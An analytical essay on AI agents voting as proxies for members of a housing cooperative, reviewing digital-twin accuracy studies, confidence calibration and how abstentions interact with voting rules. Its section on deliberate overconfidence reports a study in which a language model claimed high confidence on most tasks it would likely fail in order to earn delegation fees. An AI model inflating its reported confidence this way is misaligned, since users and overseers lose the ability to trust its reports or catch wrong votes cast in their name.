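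The twins scored 71.7%, random answers scored 59.2%, and people who answered the same questions again scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers. The twins therefore covered a little over half the distance from random guessing to people's own consistency. Their normalised accuracy, which is their score divided by 81.7%, is about 88%, but random answers get 72% on the same scale.

Predictions based on interviews reach similar figures. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the interviews to build agents. These agents reached a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on a standard social survey, or 0.86 with survey answers added. Agents given only demographics reached 0.74.

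The averages from Lauderdale and colleagues show how this division can make a proxy look better than it is. A proxy that knew only a person's place on the ideological line would match 62% of their answers to evenly divided questions. By the same formula, people would match their own earlier answers 69% of the time. The proxy's normalised accuracy would be about 91%, although it captured 14% of the variation in opinion.

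An operator should not use a normalised figure as the confidence *m* in the expected-value formula. Some correction may be justified, because if Maria's answers vary around a steady view, the proxy matches that view more often than the raw score suggests. In this example, it would do so 67% of the time rather than 62%, which is still far below 91%. The same variation also makes asking less reliable. A single survey answer would match her steady view 77% of the time on average, close to the 75% assumed earlier for a bare "for or against?". On an issue like that, with the mast's stakes, asking her would gain $1.00 over an ideological guess, before subtracting the cost of the question. The earlier figure of $3.50 assumed a much less accurate guess and a much more accurate answer.

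### Accurate on average, vague about the person

Average accuracy can also be high because most people give similar answers. If 80% of the cooperative's members support each motion, a proxy that always votes yes is right 80% of the time without any information about them. But it is wrong whenever its principal disagrees with the majority, which is when she has the most reason to want her own proxy.

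Peng and colleagues tested for this by inviting the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects including privacy, luxury goods and political news. The participants' digital twins answered the same questions. The researchers then removed information from the prompts to measure how much it had contributed.

| What the model read about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
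|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model a person's answers to more than two hours of questions improved its accuracy by 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person, and by a statistically insignificant 0.002 over one given demographic facts. The answers from these models, or "twins", were closer to the uninformed model's answers than to those of the people they represented. The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

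The long questionnaire does somewhat better in the correlation column, which measures whether the twins put people in the right order on each question. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate something 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographics might both answer 3, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the second pair shows who gave the higher rating. For a proxy, getting the order right can matter more than the size of the error. If 4 or more counted as a vote in favour, the second pair would get both votes right and the first pair only one.

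Even so, 0.197 is a weak correlation. By the formula used above, it implies a match of about 56% on an evenly divided yes-or-no motion, so a guess on the mast would be worth about 63 cents. The correlation was lower for political questions than for other subjects. Newer models don't seem to do much better. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, reran the original Twin-2K-500 tasks with several of them and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

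Zhang and Ma found much higher correlations when they compared one person's answers across several questions, but high correlations are easier to get this way. Nearly everyone in Maria's cooperative would rate fixing a leak above raising the rent, so a twin can rank her preferences roughly correctly from what people generally like. That ranking would not show whether she differs from her neighbours about the mast. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues also calculated their much higher correlation across questions for each person.

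The errors are also biased in particular directions. In the first Twin-2K-500 study, about 45% of participants supported more deportations, so at most 55% opposed them, but 74% of the twins did. If the twins had been voting, many of these errors would have fallen on the same side instead of cancelling out. In the later studies, twins tended to see technology as safer and more under human control than their human counterparts did. A proxy with that tendency might underestimate any worry Maria has about radio waves, although nobody has tested twins on telephone masts.

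Some people get better predictions than others. All six Brazilian models were more accurate for left-wing participants than for conservatives or centrists, and for college graduates than for everyone else. The American twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for political moderates. Small differences in accuracy can produce large differences in influence, because the value of a guess depends on 2*m* − 1, where *m* is the probability that the guess is right. A member whose proxy is right 70% of the time gets twice as much value from it as one whose proxy is right 60% of the time.

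### Familiar questions and new ones

Researchers test a model on held-out data, meaning answers they did not show it. The kind of data they hold out varies a great deal, and an unaddressed issue is close to the hardest case. The Brazilian experiment tested the model on new people but used proposals it had already seen. Gudiño-Rosero puts predictions about proposals outside the original 67 in a separate category and did not test them. A housing cooperative could use the Brazilian method only if some members had already voted on the mast and their votes could help predict the others'.

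Other studies hold out questions instead of people, but the record often includes answers to similar questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 participants in a German household panel that asks about work, family, possessions and the use of time. They tested the twins on 183 held-out questions from the same panel. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation across people was 0.590, about three times the correlation in Peng and colleagues' new studies. Different models and kinds of question may explain part of the gap. But you can infer a lot about someone's commute from their answer about working hours, and probably little about their view on masts. The interview study may have had a similar advantage. Its data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much of the test the interviews had already covered, as Peng and colleagues complain.

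Familiarity can also come from training: a twin whose model was trained on accounts of a famous experiment may reproduce the published result whatever its person would do. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this with default effects, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. Their twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new one. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns that results on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks do not show that twins generalise to truly new subjects.

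A model tested on new people and new questions can still have help that Maria's proxy lacks. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of three to five people in Britain who were looking for common ground on political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, everyone criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models on 5,484 examples to write the criticism in a participant's place. They then tested the models on 462 other participants and on questions not used in training.

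By their standard, a representative doesn't have to copy someone's words as long as the group gets an equally good result for its members. When a fine-tuned model replaced one participant or all of them, the revised statements scored about as well as those based on the real criticisms. A second AI model scored the statements by estimating how much each participant would agree with them, so the result still needs checking with people. Replacing one participant was also an easy test, since the mediator tended to ignore outlying criticisms.

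But the models had already read the participant's own opinion on the question. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but repeated an earlier warning that the rich would leave if it was too severe, and the larger fine-tuned model made the same point. That skill is useful for a proxy whose principal has stated a view, but Maria has said nothing about the mast for a model to restate. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulations and do not recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

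Longer or better organised records help only a little. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that accuracy rose as they added survey answers, but that the most informative three quarters of the questions supplied most of the benefit. Peng and colleagues got much the same results from a summary a tenth as long as the full record. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model reorganise each record into sections on background, way of making decisions, and values and preferences. In a test on 100 people, this improved accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points over the raw answers. Most of the gain came from the values and preferences section, and it appeared mainly in predictions of what people would buy. If that carries over to voting, an operator with ten minutes of Maria's time should ask what matters to her rather than collect more facts about her.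 None of these results supports the 90% accuracy that Event Horizon assumed for agents whose users had answered questions for two minutes.

### Thirty students and ten shareholder proposals

*Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Piper Fleming, Madeleine Mayhew and the political scientist who writes Free Systems, describes the experiment closest to a working voting proxy. It took place in 2026 in a class of thirty undergraduates at Stanford's business school. Before the class, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without being told why. In class, each student talked to an AI agent about how they would vote. The system saved their answers in a file and added the file to the prompt of a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which then voted on the ten proposals.

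On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes. The essay compares this with the 50% expected from coin tosses, but 50% is the right baseline only if the class split evenly. If seven students in ten voted the same way on a typical proposal, an agent that followed the majority would score 70% without interviewing anyone. The students also voted only once, so nobody knows how often they would have voted the same way a second time.

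Two agents got all ten votes right. The student behind one of them began with a paragraph about the issues she cared about most, including labour, gender and inequality, and then answered about twenty questions. When she noticed that the agent kept returning to subjects her paragraph had covered, she told it to ask ten quick questions that it predicted she would find hard and controversial, given everything she had said. It then asked about gun control and health care, on which it had no information about her views.

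The other student answered only a few questions about proposals and then had the agent interview him about his values. He told it to challenge his answers and see whether he could defend them. The agent periodically summarised its conclusions about him, and he responded.

Both methods make sense because each student looked for places where the agent was likely to be wrong, whereas most of the questions in an ordinary questionnaire may only confirm what earlier answers showed. Other students tried equally inventive approaches but didn't get a perfect score. One stopped after ten questions and asked the agent what it had assumed about him. Another had her agent infer her values from the newsletters she reads, which is the kind of evidence that misled Sylvia's avatar.

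The essay puts the chance of two perfect scores from coin-tossing agents at about 1 in 4,600 (for thirty agents it is nearer 1 in 2,500). But the agents did better than chance on average. If each had a 62% chance of getting each vote right, about one class in 38 would have two or more perfect scores. Such classes would be more common if some students were easier to predict than others, for instance because they supported every proposal of a certain kind. Students with clear and consistent views may also be the ones who enjoy defending them against an agent, in which case the debate would be wrongly credited with accuracy that came from the clarity of their views.

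Ten votes are too few to measure one agent's accuracy. An agent with a true accuracy of 75% would get all ten right about one time in 18. Distinguishing that agent from one with 62% accuracy would take roughly a hundred votes. To find out whether the interviews made the difference, the class would also have to assign students to interview styles at random.

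## When a proxy's confidence can be trusted

Because the accuracy of inferred votes varies so much, Maria's proxy needs a confidence figure for the mast vote in particular before it can decide whether to vote or ask. The figure also has to be calibrated. For example, about 80% of the guesses the proxy makes at 80% confidence should turn out right.

### Three ways to get a number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token it might write next. If the model must answer only "yes" or "no", the operator can use these probabilities to measure its confidence. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 is 70% confident. This method fails when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the reasoning ends in a yes, the probability of "yes" is then close to 1, no matter how much doubt the model expressed earlier.

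The operator can get around this by running the same prompt twenty times. If fourteen runs end in yes, the confidence is again 0.7. The result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At zero the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so the runs agree whether or not the answer is right. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, set the temperature to zero when they had four models fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users. Repeated runs were almost identical, but the models did not consistently reproduce the users' answers.

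Rewording the question is a harder test. The operator can ask whether Maria would want to lease the roof, and then whether she would want to keep it free of equipment. If the proxy answers yes to both, its answer depends on the phrasing, not on anything it knows about her. Pochampally (2026) found in *DelegationBench* that switching between equivalent ways of asking whether an AI agent should go ahead with a task changed how often it went ahead by up to 52.5 percentage points.

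The operator can also ask the model how sure it is. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) had models infer which of two responses a described person would prefer and state their certainty from 1 to 100. This works with any model, but the stated figures tend to be too high, especially for the model's own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answer when it was presented as their own and as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were presented as the user's and as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's. An operator might therefore get a more accurate figure by presenting the proxy's guess to the model as somebody else's.

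*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than token probabilities did, but both helped predict when a model would decline to answer. A model that decides for itself when to abstain therefore relies partly on the weaker predictor of accuracy.

### How overconfidence defeats a threshold

Once the proxy's confidence is expressed as a number, a few lines of ordinary software can compare it with a threshold. The proxy votes on motions above the threshold and returns the rest to its principal. Leaving the comparison to software seems wiser than telling the model to ask when unsure. All ten models Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action, but they followed explicit rules almost perfectly.

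The sorting depends on the proxy's confidence being accurate. Suppose Maria's proxy is 90% confident in its guess about the mast, but guesses of this kind are right 60% of the time. With $5 at stake in her vote on the mast and a 95% chance that the vote is right after she answers, the proxy values a question at 50 cents, when it is worth $3.50. If the question costs her $1, the proxy doesn't ask, and she gets a guess worth $1.00 instead of an answer worth $3.50 after costs. She loses $2.50 and gets no sign of the loss. The opposite mistake costs less here. A proxy that is 60% confident in a guess that is right 90% of the time asks a $1 question worth 50 cents, so she loses 50 cents.

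If a wrong vote counts three times as much as a right one, overconfidence also keeps the proxy from abstaining when it should. The proxy can't reach Maria, and its 90% confidence is well above the 75% threshold, so it votes. The expected gain at that confidence is $3.00, but the vote actually loses her $3.00 on average.

An operator who finds that guesses made with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time can relabel them as 60%. This fixes the calibration, but it doesn't separate good guesses from bad ones if the model gave them all similar confidence. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) shows this problem in predictions of what people would "like" online. An off-the-shelf mid-sized model was right 54% of the time, less often than a simple rule based on each user's past likes (59%). Its average confidence was 75% when it was right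 and 72% when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could separate the two well.

A smaller model fine-tuned on this kind of data was right 71% of the time, and its average confidence was 73% on right answers and 64% on wrong ones. Fine-tuning cut its calibration error from 0.165 to 0.009. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence. So an operator can make a proxy's confidence trustworthy if it has plenty of past choices of the same kind to train on.

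An issue the principal hasn't addressed is, almost by definition, a different kind of case from those they have. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's raw confidence became unreliable on questions from a new source, and a correction worked better when fitted partly on unfamiliar questions. If an operator corrects the proxy's confidence using motions about rents and repairs, the correction may not hold for motions about masts. The operator would do better to hide some subjects from the proxy altogether, have it guess the principal's views on them, and fit the correction to those guesses.

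The same paper distinguishes two error rates that are easy to confuse: the chance that a system answers a given question wrongly, and the share of its answers that are wrong. If an operator promises at most five wrong votes per hundred motions, a proxy that votes on only ten of them and gets five wrong is within the limit, even though half its votes were wrong.

### A 75% threshold in use

In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) tested a confidence threshold for a model's guesses on people who could then check them. Each of 88 crowd workers, who are paid to answer online surveys, answered 25 demographic questions and three surveys on subjects such as immigration, crime and health care. GPT-4o then predicted the worker's answers to 43 further questions on a seven-point scale. The system filled in an answer if its token probability was above 75%, and otherwise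 left the question to the worker. The workers also answered the filled-in questions themselves before seeing the model's answers.

| Answers | Share | Average confidence | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in by the model | 51.1% | 88.8% | 0.97 |
| Left to the worker | 48.9% | 51.0% | 1.47 |
| All | 100% | 70.4% | 1.22 |

The confidence figures were informative, since the model's error was about a third smaller on the answers it filled in than on those it left. But the threshold helps an operator less than that suggests. Error was 0.97 on the answers the model filled in, a fifth lower than the 1.22 it would have been had the model filled in everything, and achieving this meant handing back half the questions. On the accuracy scale used for the Twin-2K-500 twins, the improvement is from about 0.80 to 0.84.

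The model was also overconfident. If 88.8% of the filled-in answers had matched exactly, the average error would have been at most 0.67 points, because no answer could be off by more than six. The actual average error was 0.97, so at least 16% of the answers must have missed. If the misses averaged two points, nearly half of the answers were wrong.

Many of those misses would not have changed a vote. If the model predicts 6 for someone who answers 7, the proxy still votes the right way. It votes the wrong way when the prediction and the answer fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, such as 5 and 3. The averages don't show how often that happened, so nobody can convert 0.97 into a share of wrong votes. The test was also easier than the mast question, because its 43 questions came from the same six studies as the questions the workers had already answered.

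Chan and colleagues also told the model to write a dollar sign if the worker's record did not reveal the answer. There were 3,784 answers to predict, from 88 workers and 43 questions, and the results include numerical predictions for at least 3,776 of them. The model apparently almost never declined to answer, even though its average confidence on half the questions was 51%. Giving a model the option to decline therefore seems to be a poor substitute for a confidence threshold.

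### Agents that judge their own memory

Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users, lets each agent decide whether it knows enough about its user's views to join a debate (Low, Duys and colleagues, *HABERMOLT*, 2026). The agent interviews its user and keeps a free-text memory of the user's views. At intervals that the user sets, it looks through the open debates and joins only those for which it judges this memory sufficient. It writes a short opinion in the user's name and ranks the group statements that other agents have proposed. A voting rule then picks the winning statement from all the rankings. Users can be unaware of most debates their agents have joined. Users can also send their agent to a particular debate, in which case it first interviews them on the topic.

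When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To test whether the agents judged their memories reliably, they measured how similar opinions in the same debate were. Software converts each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed a topic interview. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". All but about one of the agents had a substantial memory of their user, but Low and colleagues counted a memory as substantial if it had at least 200 characters, which is two or three sentences.

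Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were slightly more similar to the others (the correlation between memory length and similarity was +0.15), whereas their opinions should have been more distinctive if thin memories were the problem. A single model's tendencies don't seem to explain the similarity either. Some users run their own agents, presumably on a variety of models, and those agents' opinions were just as alike (a similarity of 0.747).

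The most likely explanation is that when the memory contains little on a topic, the model supplies the opinion it would have written for anyone. Interviewing the user about the topic replaces some of that generic opinion with the user's own. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users chose which debates to be interviewed about. They may have picked topics on which they hold unusual views or on which people disagree more. Low and colleagues add that users whose agents have long memories may be a narrower group than other users. Similar wording can also hide different positions, and people who join a site about AI may actually agree about AI. A cleaner test would have each agent write an opinion from memory, interview its user, and then write a second opinion on the same topic.

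Work on digital twins supports the same explanation more directly. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested gave answers closer to an uninformed model's than to those of the people they represented, and closer still to those of a model that knew only the person's demographics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.132 from the demographics-only model's and by 0.252 from the person's. When Di Cursi and colleagues removed users' posts from the prompt, the predictions were in some cases no less accurate. For the trait of openness, one model's average error on a five-point scale was 0.49 with a person's posts and 0.47 without them.

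In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven models eight of a survey respondent's own answers together with a stranger's demographic profile. Among the real respondents, people with incomes above $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than people earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own shares or similar investments outside a retirement account. In a typical model's answers, this gap was 51 points when respondents were grouped by the income in the stranger's profile, but 2 points when they were grouped by their real income. The models followed the profile, and the respondent's own eight answers had little effect.

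An operator can run a simple version of these tests on every motion by having the proxy predict Maria's vote with and without her record. If the proxy gives an 80% chance of a yes vote with the record and 78% without it, its confidence comes almost entirely from the model's assumptions about masts.

The vote can still have value to her, because under the expected-value formula a guess that is right 70% of the time is worth the same wherever its accuracy comes from. But the model's default may not even match what most people want. In Wang and colleagues' tests, when models were given a person's earlier answers but no demographics, their estimates of how the whole sample had answered were off by 22 to 51 percentage points. A statistical model fitted to other people's answers to the same questions was off by about 2. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) got much closer to real distributions by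 asking models for the distribution itself instead of one person's answer, but it found that models were far better at matching a group than any individual in it.

### What users corrected

Habermolt emails users once a week about something their agent did, so they can catch these errors. A language model scores each unreviewed action for the risk that it misrepresents the user. The email leads with the riskiest action and links to a page where the user can edit the opinion, have it rewritten or withdraw it.

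Of 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may not have looked, so the lack of revisions is weak evidence that the agents were right. The emails may also miss the cases that matter most here, where the user has no stated view. The scoring model compares each action with the agent's stored memory, so it is good at noticing contradictions, but it has nothing to compare against when the memory doesn't address the issue.

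Low and colleagues examined twelve exchanges in which a user told an agent what was wrong with its opinion. About half were prompted by a one-off email that picked out risky actions. Some users thought the agent had overstated their view, and had it change "essential" to "supporting" or "always" to "generally". Others asked for a consideration the agent had left out. One couldn't understand the opinion and asked for simpler words. Nine exchanges ended with a saved revision, two of them after the user had rewritten parts by hand. In one of the other three, the user objected that central planning had not worked in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

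Overstating a principal's view or omitting part of it can change the vote, because a ballot can't record a qualified view. If Maria would accept the mast only with a guarantee against damage to the roof, and the motion offers none, a proxy that drops the condition votes the wrong way. A correction after the vote would come too late. Even on Habermolt, where opinions can still be revised, a correction updates the agent's memory for future debates but doesn't change similar opinions it has already submitted. The site also doesn't record whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed their mind, so an operator could not safely use these revisions to measure the agents' accuracy.

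### Whose votes a common threshold removes

Wang and colleagues found more evidence that models predict some groups badly, beyond the digital twins' uneven accuracy by education, income and politics. The models they tested shrank or reversed many of the differences between groups. On questions about people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, the typical model reproduced 76% of the differences found in the survey. On questions about attitudes it reproduced 22%, compared with 77% for the statistical model. The models were worst at reproducing differences by religion and ethnic origin. In the survey, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so. Larger models did better, but the best of them, including recent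 commercial ones, reproduced only about 60% of all the differences in that survey.

Within any group, predictions are also less accurate for people with unusual characteristics. When GPT-4 answered as Facebook users one question at a time, its average error on openness was 0.5 points. The error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and about 0.2 for the most open quarter. These were personality scores from older models, so they are only indirect evidence about votes. However, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that accuracy was broadly balanced across gender, age group and household stage. The other studies found the largest errors on different characteristics, so both results could be right.

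The effect of unequal accuracy on a group depends on whether the proxies' confidence reflects the difference. Suppose guesses are right 85% of the time for four fifths of the cooperative's members and 60% of the time for the remaining fifth. Overall, 80% of the guesses are right, so if the proxies report 80% confidence for everybody, an operator who checks all members together will find perfect calibration. With a 75% threshold, the proxies will vote on every member's behalf. If a wrong vote counts three times as much as a right one, each guess on a motion like the mast gains a member of the larger group $2.00 on average and costs a member of the smaller group $3.00.

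If the operator checks each group separately and corrects the figures, confidence in the guesses about the minority drops to 60%, below the threshold. Their proxies stop casting bad votes for them, but if the fallback is to abstain, some 200 members lose their say on every such motion. If the fallback is to ask, those 200 get all the questions. One researcher interviewed by Chan and colleagues wanted a system to be "95% accurate, for everyone, not 99% for some and 89% for others". A threshold can't make the model equally accurate for everyone. It only affects whether the members whom the model predicts badly get wrong votes, get no votes or have to spend time answering questions, and only answering questions gets their views into the result.

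### When high confidence pays

The errors discussed so far have been unintentional, but an agent may also exaggerate its confidence deliberately. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task. The agent knows whether it will probably succeed and reports high or low confidence, and the user then decides whether to delegate. Honest reporting can't last in this model. If users believed every report, they would blame bad luck when an agent failed after reporting high confidence, so the agent could exaggerate, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

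They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points without the fee and 19 with it. With the fee, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers also fell by half, which made confidence less useful for telling them apart. Of the answers it gave at 90% confidence or more, 87% were right without the fee and 74% with it.

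Arghal and colleagues calculate that the model's behaviour in the first experiment would eliminate 68% of what a trusting user could gain from delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the agent exaggerates its confidence, because the user can't tell good tasks from bad ones when the agent reports high confidence on both.

The model in these experiments was told about revenue, which a voting proxy need not be. But the proxy's operator chooses the model, the training and the threshold, and may have reasons to want more votes and fewer questions. Event Horizon, for example, argued for its agents partly by citing how many of them would vote. An operator whose proxies exaggerate their confidence also runs little risk of being found out. A user who delegates a programming task soon notices if the program doesn't run, but Maria may never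 learn that her proxy guessed wrong about the mast.

Somebody therefore has to check the proxy's confidence, and Chan and colleagues' design offers a way to do it. The principal answers a few of the questions that the proxy was confident enough to handle alone, without first seeing its choices. Twenty answers are enough to expose a large exaggeration. A proxy that is right 90% of the time should match about 18 of them, while one that is right 60% of the time should match about 12 and would match 18 or more in only about one in 280 checks. The questions must be selected at random, unlike the risky cases in Habermolt's emails, and must include subjects that the principal had never discussed with the proxy. Ideally, someone other than the operator would pick them.

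## What an abstention does to the result

The expected-value formula gives an abstention a value of zero, which is right only under some voting rules. Suppose 400 members of Maria's cooperative vote for the mast and 350 vote against it. One member is travelling and has no proxy. The remaining 250, including Maria, have proxies but have never told them anything about masts, and all 250 proxies abstain.

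| Rule | Ballots never submitted | Abstentions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Passes, 400 to 350 | Passes, 400 to 350 |
| Majority of members present, in person or by proxy | Passes, 400 of 750 | Fails, 400 of 1,000 |
| Majority of all members | Fails, 400 of 1,001 | Fails, 400 of 1,001 |
| Two thirds of votes cast | Fails, 53% | Fails, 53% |
| Majority of votes cast, with a quorum of 800 | Invalid, 750 ballots | Passes, 400 to 350 |

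Under a simple majority of votes cast, abstentions are neutral. Under a majority of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and so does a recorded abstention under a majority of members present. Under either of these last two rules, if an operator has told its proxy to abstain whenever its confidence is below 75%, the proxy will in effect vote against the mast for a member it estimates is 74% likely to want it.

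The form of the abstention matters too. When the rule counts members present, the motion passes if abstainers cast no ballot and fails if they record an abstention. With the quorum, these effects are reversed. Software that always abstains in the same way will therefore help supporters of change under one rule and opponents under another, probably without its operator intending either.

### If the proxies guess instead

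Suppose 200 of the 250 silent principals would favour the mast and 50 would oppose it. Each proxy guesses right 62% of the time, the rate in the Stanford class, and its errors are independent of the others'. The supporters' proxies then cast about 124 yes votes and 76 no votes, and the opponents' proxies cast about 19 yes votes and 31 no votes. This adds about 143 yes votes and 107 no votes to the count, so the mast wins by about 543 to 457 and now passes under every rule in the table except the two-thirds rule. About 95 of the 250 guesses are wrong, but the result under each rule is the same as if the members' real views had been counted, with 600 of the 1,000 in favour.

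But the guesses understate these members' support for the mast. Their real majority of 150 shrinks to 36, because inference with accuracy *m* keeps only 2*m* − 1 of a group's margin, which is 24% when *m* is 62%. Suppose the other members had voted 360 for the mast and 390 against. The mast would then have failed if these members' proxies abstained, but passed by 560 to 440 if they voted according to the members' real views. Inferred votes would pass it by 503 to 497 on average, but chance errors would still defeat it more than a third of the time.

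Under a two-thirds rule, weak guesses can defeat a proposal that would pass if the proxies abstained. Suppose the other members had voted 520 to 230 for the mast. That is 69%, enough to pass it without the silent principals, and their real views would raise it to 72%. Their inferred votes would lower it to about 66.3%, just short of two thirds, and the mast would fail about two times in three, even though the silent principals favour it by four to one. It takes two yes votes to offset each no vote under this rule, and 76 of the 107 inferred no votes belong to members who want the mast.

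All of these figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic if one model runs every proxy. At the other extreme, all 250 proxies follow the model's default and vote the same way. On a motion that divides their principals 200 to 50, they match either 80% or 20% of those principals. An average accuracy of 62% would mean that they take the majority's side on seven such motions in ten. On the other three, they cast 250 votes for the side that only 50 of their principals support. In that case the mast would lose by 600 to 400, although it would have passed by a simple majority if the proxies had abstained. An operator who knows only that its proxies are 62% accurate can't tell whether they err independently or all vote the same way.

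### Quorums and the no-show paradox

A turnout quorum is supposed to stop a handful of people from deciding for everyone, but it also gives opponents of a proposal a reason not to vote. The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), written by the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, gives an example in which 48% of the electorate favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% intend to abstain. Under a rule that half the electorate must take part, the proposal passes if the opponents vote, because turnout is 53%, but fails if they stay at home, because turnout is then 48%.

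Italy held a vote under such a rule in June 2025. The results were valid only if more than half of the electorate voted. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship* explains that four questions were about labour law and one was about reducing the residence required to apply for citizenship from ten years to five for adults from outside the EU. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's coalition openly supported abstention, according to AP's *Italy's referendum on citizenship and job protections fails because of low turnout* (2025), and turnout was 30.6%. Africanews' *Italy's referendum on citizenship and labour laws fails due to low turnout* (2025) reports that Meloni went to a polling station in Rome but did not cast a ballot.

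Among those who voted, 88.9% said yes to the question on unfair dismissal (Italy News' *No quorum in referendum yet strong “Yes” vote* gives similar figures for two other labour questions). Ignoring blank and spoiled ballots, that is about 27% of the electorate in favour and 3% against. If another 20% of the electorate had turned out and all voted no, the referendum would have been valid and the measure would have passed by about 27% to 23%, so those opponents opposed it more effectively by staying at home.

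Maria's proxy could face the same problem. Suppose it knows for certain that she is against the mast, the quorum is 800, and the other ballots stand at 420 to 379 in favour. Those 799 ballots are one short of the quorum, so the vote is invalid without hers. If her proxy votes no, the quorum is met and the mast wins by 420 to 380. If recorded abstentions count towards the quorum, abstaining also lets the mast win, and the proxy can block it only by submitting no ballot. In the expected-value formula, *π* is negative here, because casting the vote lowers the chance that her side wins.

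A proxy that doesn't submit a ballot because it has no instructions helps the motion's opponents by making the quorum harder to reach, even if its principal is indifferent or in favour. But if 800 members had proxies that automatically recorded abstentions instead, every meeting would reach the quorum and two members could outvote one, which the quorum was meant to prevent. A cooperative with many proxies would therefore have to decide whether an abstention that no member has considered counts as taking part.

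The Venice Commission advises against turnout quorums. It also advises against requiring approval by a minimum share of registered voters, except on matters of fundamental constitutional significance. An approval requirement does at least remove opponents' incentive to stay away, because a missing ballot and a no vote both leave the number of approvals unchanged.

Voting theorists call it a no-show paradox when people get a better result by staying away than by voting sincerely. It can arise even without a quorum rule if members rank several options. Suppose the cooperative is choosing among a mast, solar panels and a roof garden, and it eliminates the option with the fewest first choices before counting again. 390 members rank the mast first. Another 300 rank the panels first and the mast second. The other 310, including Maria, rank the garden first, the panels second and the mast last.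 The panels are eliminated, their 300 votes move to the mast, and the mast wins by 690 to 310. If Maria and 19 others with her ranking had stayed away, the garden would have been eliminated instead, and the panels would have beaten the mast by 590 to 390.

Twenty proxies that predicted those rankings perfectly would have given their principals the outcome they like least. But this isn't much of a reason to abstain in general, since a proxy can rarely predict everyone else's rankings well enough to recognize such a situation. A quorum is easier to exploit, because the Italian coalition needed to know only that most people were unlikely to vote.

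### Leaving the decision to people who know more

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) makes the strongest case for abstaining under an ordinary majority rule. It shows that a voter who knows little can be better off abstaining, even when voting is free and the voter has a clear idea of which side is probably right.

Suppose everyone in the cooperative wants the mast if the roof can bear it, and nobody wants it otherwise. One member has read the engineer's report and votes accordingly. Maria's proxy has not read it but is 90% sure that the roof is too weak, and nobody else votes. If the proxy abstains, the informed member decides and gets it right. If the proxy votes no, it usually agrees with the informed member and changes nothing. But one time in ten the roof is sound, the two votes tie, and a coin toss gives the wrong result half the time. Voting no therefore adds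 a 5% chance of the wrong outcome, which costs Maria $25 on average if the wrong outcome would cost her $500.

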